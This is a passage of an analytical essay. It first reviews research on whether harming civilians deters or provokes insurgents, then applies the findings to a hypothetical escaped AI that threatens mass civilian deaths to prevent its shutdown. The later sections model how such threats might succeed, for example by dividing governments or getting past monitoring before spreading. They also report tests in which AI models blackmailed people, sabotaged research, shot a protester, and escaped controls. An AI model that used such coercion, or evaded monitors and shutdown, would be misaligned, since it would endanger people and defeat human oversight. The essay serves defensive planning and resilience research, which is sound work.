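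Comparing hamlets on either side of the cut-offs therefore comes close to an experiment. Dell and Querubin found that the two groups were similar before they received their scores. They also found no difference during a 1969 trial, when the computer calculated scores but nobody sent them to the planners. This suggests that the bombing caused the later differences.

Moving from no bombing to the average amount raised the chance that a village had a Vietcong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, compared with an average of 38 per cent. It raised the chance of a Vietcong attack on local security forces, officials or civilians by 9 points and lowered the chance that the local government collected taxes by 25 points. Dell and Querubin found little sign that the bombing had simply moved the insurgents elsewhere.

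These estimates apply most directly to hamlets near a cut-off, where the choice between slightly more and slightly less bombing was close. They also reflect the effect of a campaign more than a single raid, because bombing worsened a hamlet's next score, which led to more bombing. Still, they are the strongest evidence from any of these wars that indiscriminate violence backfired.

Some of the bombing came with an explicit threat. Kocher and colleagues quote a leaflet that urged villagers to follow 70,000 others who had gone over to the government, and warned that those who stayed would never know when more bombs would fall. The leaflet offered some assurance, but only to people who left their homes. A family that stayed and refused to help the Vietcong gained nothing, because it was as likely to be bombed as neighbours who did help them.

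### Accidental killings in Iraq

In *Who Takes the Blame?*, Condra and Shapiro (2012) studied civilians in Iraq whom the American-led Coalition or the insurgents killed while fighting each other. They followed 104 districts week by week from February 2004 to February 2009, using military records of about 169,000 insurgent attacks and a count of civilian deaths by the organisation Iraq Body Count.

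Condra and Shapiro's comparison also depends on chance, because whether a stray bullet kills someone in a firefight can depend on who happens to be near a window. They compared weeks with similar recent histories of insurgent attacks but different numbers of civilian deaths. When the Coalition had killed civilians, insurgent attacks rose for the next two to five weeks. A typical incident, in which two civilians died, led to about 0.9 extra attacks in an average district the following week. When insurgents had killed civilians, their attacks fell, but this effect was weaker and lasted only about a week.

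The paper suggests that information from civilians explains both results. Iraqis angry with the Coalition told it less about the insurgents, and those angry with the insurgents told it more. The types of attack support this explanation. After Coalition killings, insurgents made more attacks with rifles and roadside bombs, which a tip from a neighbour can easily disrupt. They made fewer attacks with rockets and other weapons fired from a distance, which neighbours are less able to give away.

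The direction of the effect is more reliable than the number of extra attacks, which is very uncertain. Condra and Shapiro's regression on all the districts gave an estimate for each civilian killed by the Coalition that was about sixty times smaller than the one from their comparison of similar weeks. In the regression, the effect was clear only in religiously or ethnically mixed districts, while in the comparison of similar weeks it was larger in Sunni districts.

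Accidental deaths may also affect people differently from deliberate punishment. An apology or compensation might reduce anger after an accident, while a deliberate killing can carry a threat that an accident does not. American troops sometimes punished Iraqis collectively. Near the village of Dhuluaya, north of Baghdad, they bulldozed orchards and told a local delegation they had done so because people knew who was in the resistance but had not told the troops. The German notice of March 1944 in Greece used the same reasoning. Condra and Shapiro mention the Dhuluaya case but did not measure what happened there afterwards.

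### House demolitions in Israel and the Palestinian territories

Israel's demolition of Palestinian houses is the closest thing to a test of whether punishing bystanders deters attackers. The practice goes back to emergency regulations that the British introduced in Palestine in 1945. Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015), in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, studied its use during the second Palestinian uprising, from 2000 to 2005.

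The Israeli army demolished houses mainly as punishment or as a precaution. In punitive demolitions, it destroyed or sealed the homes of suicide attackers and of people suspected or convicted of violence. In precautionary demolitions, it destroyed houses because of their location, for example near an army post or the Egyptian border, regardless of what the residents had done.

Benmelech and colleagues counted the suicide attackers who came from each district in the following month. They allowed for lasting differences between districts and for events that affected all districts at once. An increase in punitive demolitions of one standard deviation, a measure of how much their number usually varied, reduced the number of suicide attackers from an average district by 11.7 per cent. An increase of one standard deviation in precautionary demolitions raised it by 48.7 per cent.

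A standard deviation may represent a different number of houses for each type of demolition, so the two percentages do not show that one precautionary demolition did four times as much harm as one punitive demolition did good. The data on precautionary demolitions also cover only 2004 and 2005, and most of those demolitions were in the Gaza Strip. Still, the two effects were in opposite directions.

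The study classes punitive demolitions as selective violence, because the army chose each house for what someone who lived there had done. But demolition was a collective punishment for the parents, brothers and sisters who lost their home, since they might have had no part in the attack. No army can punish a suicide attacker after a successful attack, so the personal punishment in the formula (pS) is close to zero and any deterrence has to work through other people. Attackers are most likely to care about their own families, which means a high w. The threat also included some assurance, because a family could expect to keep its house if none of its members took part in an attack.

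Israeli officials described cases in which relatives contacted the army to stop an attack and save their homes. These cases suggest that families can be useful informers, but officials had an interest in publicising them. The German threat to resisters' families in France in 1942 was much harsher and did not stop the attacks. One likely reason is that the Germans often did not know who the attackers were, so they could not reliably identify their families.

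Punitive demolitions require good intelligence and enough control to enter a town, and an army with both can also arrest people. Benmelech and colleagues tried to separate the effect of demolitions from that of arrests by using unplanned delays in the approval of demolitions, and still found that demolitions had an effect. But in an earlier version of the study, Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2010) reported that this effect faded with time and with distance from the demolished house. They also acknowledge that the policy might increase other kinds of attack, which they did not count.

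In *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, Dugan and Chenoweth (2012) compare Israel's punishments with its rewards and argue that a government should increase the benefits of abstaining from terrorism as well as the penalties for taking part. According to a summary by START, a terrorism research consortium, Israeli measures that rewarded abstention between 1987 and 2004 reduced attacks more than measures that focused on punishment. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance reports that repression was associated with more attacks and conciliation with fewer, especially when the measures affected Palestinians in general.

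This fits the argument about assurance, because rewarding people for staying out of violence gives them more reason to comply without making the punishment harsher. But it is hard to establish whether the policies or the changes in violence came first. A government can make concessions more easily when violence is already falling, and will probably become harsher when it expects more violence, so the pattern could appear even if neither kind of policy had much effect.

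### Why do the results differ?

Part of the disagreement could come from what the researchers counted and for how long.

| Study | Harm to civilians | Outcome measured | Period after the harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyall, Chechnya | Near-random shelling | Rebel attacks | 90 days | Fewer |
| Kocher and colleagues, Vietnam | Bombing | Vietcong control of hamlets | About three months | More |
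| Dell and Querubin, Vietnam | Bombing | Guerrilla squads, attacks, local government | Repeated bombing over the study period | More squads and attacks, weaker government |
| Condra and Shapiro, Iraq | Accidental killings by the Coalition | Insurgent attacks | Two to five weeks | More |
| Benmelech and colleagues, Israel and the Palestinian territories | Punitive demolitions | Suicide attackers | One month | Fewer |
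| Benmelech and colleagues, Israel and the Palestinian territories | Precautionary demolitions | Suicide attackers | One month | More |

Kocher and colleagues point out that insurgents who fully control a village have little need to attack anyone there, so a fall in attacks could mean that the rebels were winning. This is a reasonable warning about the Chechen result, but it cannot explain the whole difference between Chechnya and Vietnam, because Dell and Querubin also counted attacks in Vietnam and found an increase. Chechnya's rebels also became much weaker, falling from perhaps 10,000 fighters at the start of the war to fewer than 1,000 by 2005.

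The different results in Iraq and Chechnya are hard to explain by supposing that violence frightens people at first and drives them into the resistance later. The increase in Iraq began within a week, and in Chechnya Lyall found that the chance of a first rebel attack was highest in the two weeks after a strike and then declined. He did not follow the villages for years, so a slow backlash there is still possible.

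The distinction between selective and indiscriminate violence explains more. Punitive demolitions reduced attacks while precautionary ones increased them, in the same conflict and during some of the same years. The results from Vietnam and Iraq also fit Kalyvas's argument that indiscriminate violence backfires, but Chechnya is the main exception.

Kocher and colleagues suggest that the rebels' organisation could explain the different results in Chechnya and Vietnam. A Chechen group drawn from one village might have had to listen when its neighbours asked it to stop, or might have been too weak to resist them. The Vietcong had a party hierarchy and could bring in help from elsewhere, so a frightened hamlet had much less influence over them. The Chetniks, who often lived among the likely victims, differed from Tito's mobile Partisans in a similar way. The explanation is plausible, but two wars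 are too few to test it.

Control of territory probably also affects whether collective punishment deters attacks. Russia had nearly 80,000 soldiers in an area about the size of New Jersey, and Israel could send troops into Palestinian towns to demolish a particular house. In much of rural South Vietnam, the government could not protect people who turned against the Vietcong. Control does not fully explain the results, however, because Israel also carried out the precautionary demolitions that increased attacks.

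### Does overwhelming violence work?

Another possibility is that moderate violence provokes resistance while extreme violence crushes it. Lyall cites the Vietnamese province of Dinh Tuong, where massive shelling drove people into government camps and broke up the Vietcong's support networks. One Vietcong official said people hated the Americans but were frightened too. If the countryside is empty, insurgents lose their food and shelter, whatever the former inhabitants think of them. This effect owes little to deterrence, and emptying the countryside also deprives the occupier of local labour it may need. Dinh Tuong may have been unusual, since Dell and Querubin found that bombing caused only limited migration.

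Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki (2025), in *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare*, put the idea into mathematical form. They adapted a set of equations that the engineer Frederick Lanchester developed in 1916 to describe how opposing forces wear each other down. In their version, harm to civilians adds to the insurgency at a rate of

aCᵐe^(−kCⁿ) + b

C is the harm to civilians, and b is the support the insurgents would have without it. The other letters set the height and shape of the curve. The first part, Cᵐ, makes support rise as harm increases. The second part, e^(−kCⁿ), shrinks as harm increases and eventually makes support fall.

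For example, suppose b is 0 and the other constants are all 1. If C is 0.2, the harm adds about 0.16 to the insurgency. The effect peaks at about 0.37 when C is 1, and falls to about 0.07 when C is 4. A government that became harsher would therefore strengthen its enemies if C was below 1 and weaken them if C was above 1.

In the model, the amount of civilian harm also depends on how well the government can identify insurgents. With perfect information, the government harms no civilians, so it does not need to know which side of the curve it is on. With poor information, the same two forces can reach very different outcomes depending on where they start, and a small change in firepower can sometimes move them from one outcome to the other.

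Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki assumed the shape of the curve, partly on the basis of brutal campaigns in Guatemala and El Salvador, and simulated its consequences. They did not fit it to data from any war, so the model is not evidence that extreme violence works. A curve that rises and then falls can also explain almost any result after the fact, because the army can be placed on the rising side if attacks increase and on the falling side if they decrease. The model would be useful for prediction only if someone could work out beforehand where the peak was.

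The available studies do not clearly support such a curve. A typical strike in Chechnya killed one or two people, and attacks fell. American aircraft dropped about 500 pounds of explosives for every inhabitant of South Vietnam, and the bombing strengthened the insurgents. The curve would suggest the reverse. It could still fit if the harm in Chechnya is measured over the whole war, which killed an estimated 15,000 to 25,000 civilians in a small republic, instead of per strike. But any theory based on the amount of harm must define which harm counts. Dell and Querubin note that their results cannot show what far greater force, such as nuclear weapons, would have done.

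### What the studies leave out

None of these studies isolates attacks on railways, power stations or factories. Lyall counted attacks on Russian forces, their local allies and civilians, and Benmelech and colleagues counted suicide attackers. The military reports from Iraq included attacks on infrastructure, but Condra and Shapiro grouped the attacks by weapon, not target. Zhukov counted derailments in Belarus, but studied how sabotage changed reprisals rather than the reverse.

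This makes it risky to apply the results to sabotage. Bombing in Vietnam helped the Vietcong maintain village guerrilla squads, but extra recruits matter less to a small sabotage team. Information from neighbours could matter a great deal, because someone who mines a railway, like someone who plants a roadside bomb, has to spend time near the target without being reported. The Iraqi results are therefore probably the most relevant, even though the killings there were accidental. They suggest that harming civilians near a facility could make it harder to protect if the occupier depends on local people for warnings.

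The studies also provide little evidence about threats that an occupier announces and carries out only after an attack. Punitive demolitions come closest, but they threatened the families of known attackers. An occupier that cannot identify the attackers cannot single out their families.

All of these estimates come from wars fought before 2010, and researchers studying more recent conflicts have often asked broader questions. In *Why Deterrence Failed on October 7, 2023?*, Lieberman (2025) lists Hamas's attacks on Israel in 2008–09, 2012, 2014, 2021 and 2023 as failures of Israeli deterrence. Lieberman argues that repeated punishment combined with strong defences can produce a war of attrition that suits the weaker side. The argument concerns deterring Hamas as an organisation, not punishing civilians. A list of failures cannot show how many attacks the threat of retaliation prevented in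 the years between them.

Russian-occupied Ukraine would be a closer parallel to occupied Europe, because resisters there have attacked railways as well as soldiers and officials. A good study would need the dates and places of sabotage and of the arrests or punishments that followed, along with the same data from similar districts where the Russians responded differently. These records would be hard to trust while the war continues, because resisters have reason to exaggerate their successes and the Russians have reason to hide the damage and the punishments.

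## Could a hostile AI deter attacks on its facilities by threatening civilians?

Like an occupying army, an AI system that had escaped human control would depend on power stations, cables and buildings that people could attack. It might also do as occupiers have done and threaten to kill civilians if anyone cut its power. No AI is known to have made such a threat. The record of human occupiers suggests that the threat could deter people as long as they expected to be safe if they complied, but would lose most of its effect once they expected to die anyway.

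### What a hostile AI would depend on

AI researchers use the term *loss of control* for situations where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five things such systems would need to operate worldwide: communication networks, robots, factories, power supplies and the data centres that house the computers they run on. An AI might survive in one region with fewer.

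Gruetzemacher divides the possible responses into three classes, according to how much they would disrupt everyone else.

| Class | Measures against a hostile AI | Likely effect on the public |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, up to closing a single facility | Little disruption |
| 1 | Shutting down groups of data centres, cutting networks, disabling robots | Severe economic damage and broken supply chains if it lasts for days |
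| 2 | Emergency shutdown of power and production over wide areas | Loss of medical care, food and water, probably affecting billions |

Under this scheme, governments should move up a class only when the AI is doing roughly as much damage as the response would cause. They would reserve Class 2 for when people are about to lose control over their own future.

The framework describes how governments should respond, and this section adds the threat against civilians. Suppose a government is preparing a Class 1 or Class 2 shutdown, and the AI announces that it will kill a very large number of people if the shutdown goes ahead. Conclusions drawn from comparing this with occupied Europe are inferences from history, not findings of AI research.

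To make the threat, the AI would have to reveal that it existed and what it wanted to protect. An AI that could survive by hiding would have little reason to do that. Threats seem more likely from an AI that has too many visible facilities to hide, or one that people have already found.

### Would people give in or attack?

There are good reasons to expect the threat to work. Gruetzemacher doubts that leaders would order the most drastic shutdowns, even without such a threat, unless their countries had prepared to survive them. Some people might also side with the AI. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which two AI systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. In it, a minority of people, but more than a few per cent, accept the systems as a government because they would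 rather ally with a rising power than oppose it. German threats against far fewer people helped to persuade Milorg, Mihailović and de Gaulle to hold back.

Others would expect people to attack the AI's facilities no matter what it threatened. The best evidence for this comes from exercises at RAND, an American research organisation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which about 50 people, including current and former officials, played the US president's senior security advisers. They first heard that a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They then learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories.

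In all four sessions the players wanted to attack the AI. They discussed options ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. They knew that emergency measures could do serious harm and asked for better estimates of that harm. When they were unsure whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive.

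However, the AI in the exercise never communicated, so it never offered the players safety in return for restraint. The players were also risking imaginary lives. The exercises are therefore better evidence of how officials might respond to an AI that simply attacks than to one that bargains.

In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, most people refuse to accept the AI systems as a government, and the AI's supporters win the world war that follows. In another, a robotics company at war with governments releases a lethal pathogen and tries to bargain with a vaccine that only it has. The bargaining fails and most people die. The stories illustrate how a disaster could happen and are not evidence of how people would behave.

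The two sides mostly disagree about what people would expect to happen if they left the AI alone. Those expectations depend on several conditions, which the earlier formula can help separate.

### Adding the harm from the shutdown

A railway saboteur could often attack without killing any civilians, so the main danger to civilians came from the reprisal. A government that cut power to a whole region to shut down a hostile AI would itself kill people, even if the AI did not retaliate. Hospital patients in that region would be in much the same position as hostages put on trains to deter sabotage, although the AI need not have put them in that position.

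The formula therefore needs another term. A government holds back when

N(h + q1 − q0) > V

N is the number of people at risk, and h is each person's chance of dying from the shutdown itself. As before, q1 and q0 are the chances that the enemy, here the AI, kills each person with and without an attack. V is whatever else the government gains from the attack, measured in lives. The simplifying assumptions are that the leaders give every life the same weight and expect no personal punishment.

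Suppose 100 million people are at risk and the government would accept 10 million deaths to be free of the AI. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Situation | h | q1 | q0 | Net deaths expected from attacking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI makes no threat | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 5 million | Attack |
| It threatens people but needs workers | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 14 million | Hold back |
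| It needs no workers, and people trust its promise | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 44 million | Hold back |
| It needs no workers, and people expect it to kill them anyway | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 7 million | Attack |

An AI that needs workers can make only a limited threat, because mass killing would damage its own supplies, but that need also gives people some reason to believe it will leave them alone. An AI that needs nobody can threaten far worse. That threat could be the strongest in the table or one of the weakest, depending entirely on q0. Here q0 reflects what people believe about the AI's plans, whether or not they are right.

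The comparison makes sense only if the two sides are fairly evenly matched. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* limits a similar analysis to AI systems roughly as powerful as humans, because a vastly stronger system would have almost nothing to fear from a conflict. It would not need to threaten anyone to protect its data centres.

### Would compliance buy safety?

Goldstein uses a standard model of war in which both sides normally do better by striking a bargain, since fighting destroys some of what they are fighting over. Bargains can fail when the balance of power is changing. An AI that gained computers and improved itself could demand better terms next year, so people would have little reason to trust the terms it offered now. For example, at the end of Critch and Tsimerman's story, the surviving humans live comfortably under the AI systems until those systems have built an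 economy that runs without people. The systems then kill them.

People who expected this would think compliance would only postpone their deaths. Waiting would also be less attractive than it was for Milorg or Mihailović, who hoped for an Allied landing. Nobody would be coming to help against a worldwide AI, and its facilities might become harder to attack every month. People would therefore have a strong reason to attack early, even if they fully believed the threat.

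But a delay can still be valuable. A government that expected ten quiet years might use them to prepare, or might prefer a distant danger to deaths this week. Pauly's work on coercion suggests that a promise of safety does not have to be completely reliable to influence people. An AI could also build a reputation by keeping smaller promises first, which the Germans in Greece failed to do.

An agreement with one AI might not bind the others. Gruetzemacher considers swarms of separate agents as well as a single powerful system, and a government that satisfied one agent could still be attacked by another. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems territory or a place in democratic institutions so that both sides have more reason to keep agreements. Such arrangements might prevent a conflict, but they would be hard to set up after one side had threatened to kill millions.

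### Could the AI identify its attackers?

An AI might find saboteurs much more easily than the German army did. The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* points out that an AI with access to phones and other surveillance devices would have constant insight into people's plans. It recommends that leaders communicate over secure channels so that the AI has to guess their plans.

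An AI with surveillance this good would have less need to threaten everyone, because it could threaten only the people planning an attack. Evidence from later wars suggests that punishing particular people, or even their families, deters attacks better than punishing a whole area. But to punish the planners it identified, the AI would also need robots or human helpers in the right place, or some hold over the planners, such as knowledge of a secret.

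If a government ordered the shutdown, there would be little doubt about who was responsible. But the AI would have difficulty reaching officials in protected places, so it might threaten their citizens instead.

Small groups acting on their own would be harder for the AI and governments to deal with. In two of the RAND exercises, players disagreed about whether to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Some saw this as a kind of civil defence, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed and make the crisis worse. If the AI had threatened to answer any attack with mass killing, a government that wanted to comply would have to stop such groups. It might end up guarding the data centres, much as the villagers around Kerdilia set up watch posts against the partisans in 1941.

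This is probably the most plausible way for the threat to succeed, but it would work only if the AI could distinguish sabotage from an ordinary breakdown. Transformers fail and storms bring down power lines, and a government could not promise to prevent such accidents. If people thought the AI might kill them over one, q0 would rise and they would have less to gain from policing one another.

### Does the AI still need people?

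In Belarus, the German army's need for labour seems to have restrained its reprisals after railway sabotage. An AI that relied on people to run power stations and repair equipment would have a similar reason for restraint. The reason would disappear if robots could do the work. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, the last humans are killed when robots can replace them.

An AI's need for human workers would not protect everyone. It might need electricians in one country and nobody in another, and could threaten the second country to control the first. The Germans in Serbia did something similar when they spared some villagers and filled their execution quotas with Jewish prisoners. But governments whose own people were not at risk might care less about the threat.

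People whose labour the AI needed could also refuse to work, as Dutch railwaymen did in 1944. A strike damages nothing, so the workers could restore the service if the AI offered acceptable terms. The AI could try to break the strike by threatening the workers individually. If it knew where they were hiding, this would be easier for it than it was for the Germans.

An AI that needed no human labour would not necessarily want to kill people, and might be indifferent to them. But people would have less evidence that it meant to spare them, and would have to decide what to do without knowing its motives. Players in the RAND exercises faced this problem and said they needed a better understanding of a rogue AI's psychology.

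### Would it gain from carrying out the threat?

An occupier can hope that killing civilians in reprisal for an attack will prevent the next one, even though it cannot undo the first. An AI that had lost one data centre out of a thousand could reason the same way, but an AI that had lost all its power would have no facilities left to protect, and perhaps no means of retaliating.

This creates a difference between small and large attacks that did not exist for a village beside a railway. Suppose people believe that retaliation for any attack would kill 40 per cent of those at risk. Closing one data centre would not prevent retaliation, so q1 is 0.40. A complete shutdown might have a three in four chance of preventing it, so q1 falls to 0.10. If h is 0.05 for the complete shutdown and near zero for the small attack, and q0 is 0.01 for both, the small attack would lead to 39 million additional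 deaths and the complete shutdown to 14 million.

A believable threat could therefore deter ordinary sabotage but encourage a government that had already decided to act to attack all the AI's facilities at once. That would undermine Gruetzemacher's framework, in which governments start with limited measures and escalate only if these fail. A complete shutdown would also be very difficult. In a 2025 paper for RAND, Vermeer assesses what the United States could do alone, at short notice and worldwide, and finds serious limitations and risks in every technical option.

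If the AI killed a million people over one data centre, other governments would have good reason to think they were next. The RAND players preferred stronger action when they feared further attacks, which suggests that the killing could bring on the shutdown the AI wanted to avoid. People might therefore doubt that it would retaliate for minor sabotage. The AI could try to remove that doubt by making the killing automatic, but then a technical fault could set it off.

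### Who would decide to attack?

In occupied Europe, the threat of reprisals was a weaker deterrent when the person ordering the sabotage was in another country. An AI that threatened people everywhere would avoid this weakness, because every government would have citizens at risk. If it threatened only some populations, a government whose own people were safe might attack a data centre abroad.

How much this selection effect matters depends on the kind of attack. Any one government or small group could sabotage a single facility, so the AI could deter nearly everyone and still be attacked by whoever cared least about the victims or feared the AI most.

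A worldwide shutdown would require many governments to act together. Gruetzemacher expects that no single country could manage a major incident of this kind without either cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. In that case, the AI would need to frighten only a few governments that have important facilities into refusing to take part. It could offer them better terms than it offered the others, as the Germans hoped to divide moderate Norwegians from Communists. In every session, the RAND players thought that working with China would be vital.

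### A village reprisal or nuclear deterrence?

A threat to kill millions looks more like nuclear deterrence than burning a village. The main target would be a government, which could weigh the consequences and control its own forces. There might be only one decision, whereas the Germans faced hundreds of separate attacks and could adjust their reprisals as they went. None of the wars in which researchers have studied the effects of collective punishment involved harm on this scale.

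Nuclear deterrence between states works in both directions, since each side can destroy cities that the other wants to protect. Goldstein argues that AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory. Human enemies can sometimes agree to spare each other's cities because both have cities to lose. An AI with no cities would gain nothing from such an agreement, so the conflict might be harder to limit.

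People could still threaten the AI's data centres and power supplies. But the exchange would be very unequal, because people would be risking lives while the AI would be risking equipment, some of which it might be able to replace. In this respect the threat does resemble German reprisals, because the resistance had no German villages nearby to burn in return.

The historical evidence is therefore a better guide to sabotage by small groups than to a government's decision. It suggests that a threat would deter some saboteurs but not others. The Cold War might be a closer parallel for governments, but none of its nuclear threats came from an opponent that people expected to kill them eventually.

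### Could people deter the AI?

A government could respond by threatening to shut the AI down completely if it killed anyone. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, doubt that this would work. They argue that deterrence requires an opponent who perceives threats, weighs the costs and changes course to avoid punishment, and that a powerful AI outside human control is unlikely to think this way. If it could copy itself and secure its own computers and energy, sanctions and even military force might have little effect on it.

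This warning is reasonable for an AI that could easily replace whatever people destroyed, but it is less convincing in the scenario considered here. An AI that threatened civilians to protect its data centres would show that it valued those data centres and understood how threats work. Generous and colleagues also describe the AI as self-preserving, which suggests that it would have something to lose.

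The bigger problem may be assuring the AI that it will be left running if it shows restraint. People could hardly promise to leave a hostile AI running indefinitely, and the AI would be foolish to believe them if they did. Gruetzemacher warns that a system that expects people to replace it soon may take large risks. A threat to shut it down gives it no reason for restraint if it expects to be shut down whatever it does.

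### Tests of blackmail by AI systems

In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published simulations in which leading AI models blackmailed people, or let them die, to avoid being shut down or replaced. Salib notes in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025) that essentially every model tested was willing to attempt blackmail. The scenarios were fictional, and in the blackmail tests the models typically threatened an individual, such as an engineer, rather than a population.

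Anthropic has since reduced this behaviour considerably in its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the behaviour mainly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. When the model faced an unfamiliar situation in which it could take actions, it seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters often do in fiction.

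Examples of a model behaving well reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 per cent. In a separate experiment, documents about the values Anthropic wants its models to have, together with stories about well-behaved AI systems, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

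A low score on these tests does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on similar scenarios, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations, and a real conflict over shutdown would be very unfamiliar.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other kinds of failure in models from several companies. In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment and secretly sabotaged it in 11 of 20 runs. The researchers were searching for scenarios that produced failures, so such rates cannot be used to rank the models. They also mention a real case of attempted coercion, in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer to make him accept a contribution he had rejected from it.

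*We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) describes another simulation, in which models controlled an armed delivery robot. In 21 of 30 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking a warehouse entrance and then continued the delivery. Three newer models, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Astra 6.2, never shot anyone.

These results make it plausible that a future AI might try to coerce people, though recent models do so less readily in tests. The blackmail tests measured what the models did to fictional characters, so the results are almost no evidence about whether real people would give in.

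### Acting before the threat is believable

An AI that had just escaped would have few facilities and little ability to harm anyone. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a capable system has begun to operate independently but still depends on computers that people can identify. A Class 0 response might be enough during that period. Both h and q1 in the formula would be small, so a government could act without accepting many deaths.

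This depends on noticing the escape quickly. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents escaped their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff now have 30 minutes after a monitoring alarm to establish that it is false. If they don't, they pause the activity. OpenAI believes that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

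Other monitoring has had mixed results. Anthropic ran its system ten times on 40 simulated attacks. It missed 20 of them in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. Axios also points out that powerful AI systems run on many computers, so unplugging one would not shut them down. An AI that got past the monitors could use the extra time to spread, which would make its later threats more believable.

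### Preparing to survive a shutdown

If an AI had already spread, governments could still weaken its threats by preparing their countries to cope without power and networks. Gruetzemacher recommends starting with food supplies, medicines and backup power. If leaders knew most people would survive a shutdown, they would be more willing to order one, and the AI would have less reason to think they were bluffing. The players in all four RAND exercises also wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure, such as finance, food and health care.

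Jackson (2026) argues more generally, in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy. Much of the work to build resilience would also help after a natural disaster or an ordinary cyberattack, so a government could justify it without expecting an AI to rebel.

In the example of an AI that still needs workers, suppose preparation cuts the risk from the shutdown itself (h) from 0.05 to 0.01. If the AI had threatened to cut off food and electricity, the same stores and generators might also halve q1, from 0.10 to 0.05. An attack would then lead to about 5 million deaths instead of 14 million, and the government would no longer be deterred. The government would not have to trust the AI's promises or convince the AI to trust the government's.

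Food stores and generators would protect people much less against weapons, so Gruetzemacher also proposes tighter regulation of technologies that an AI could turn into weapons, and physical controls that would let people shut down power systems even if an AI controlled the software. The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* points out that defences that could stop a superintelligent AI would also protect people from a criminal or hostile state using an obedient one. That would be a huge benefit, but it also shows how strong the defences would have to be.

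Preparation has risks too. It would take years, and an AI might act sooner if it saw its threats becoming less effective. Leaders who felt safe might also order a shutdown over a false alarm. Gruetzemacher wants very strong evidence before any Class 2 shutdown, but concedes that governments may be unable to get it quickly.

The preparations would also have to cover the people under threat, not only those making the decision. In 1944, strike pay supported the Dutch railway workers but did not feed people in the western cities.
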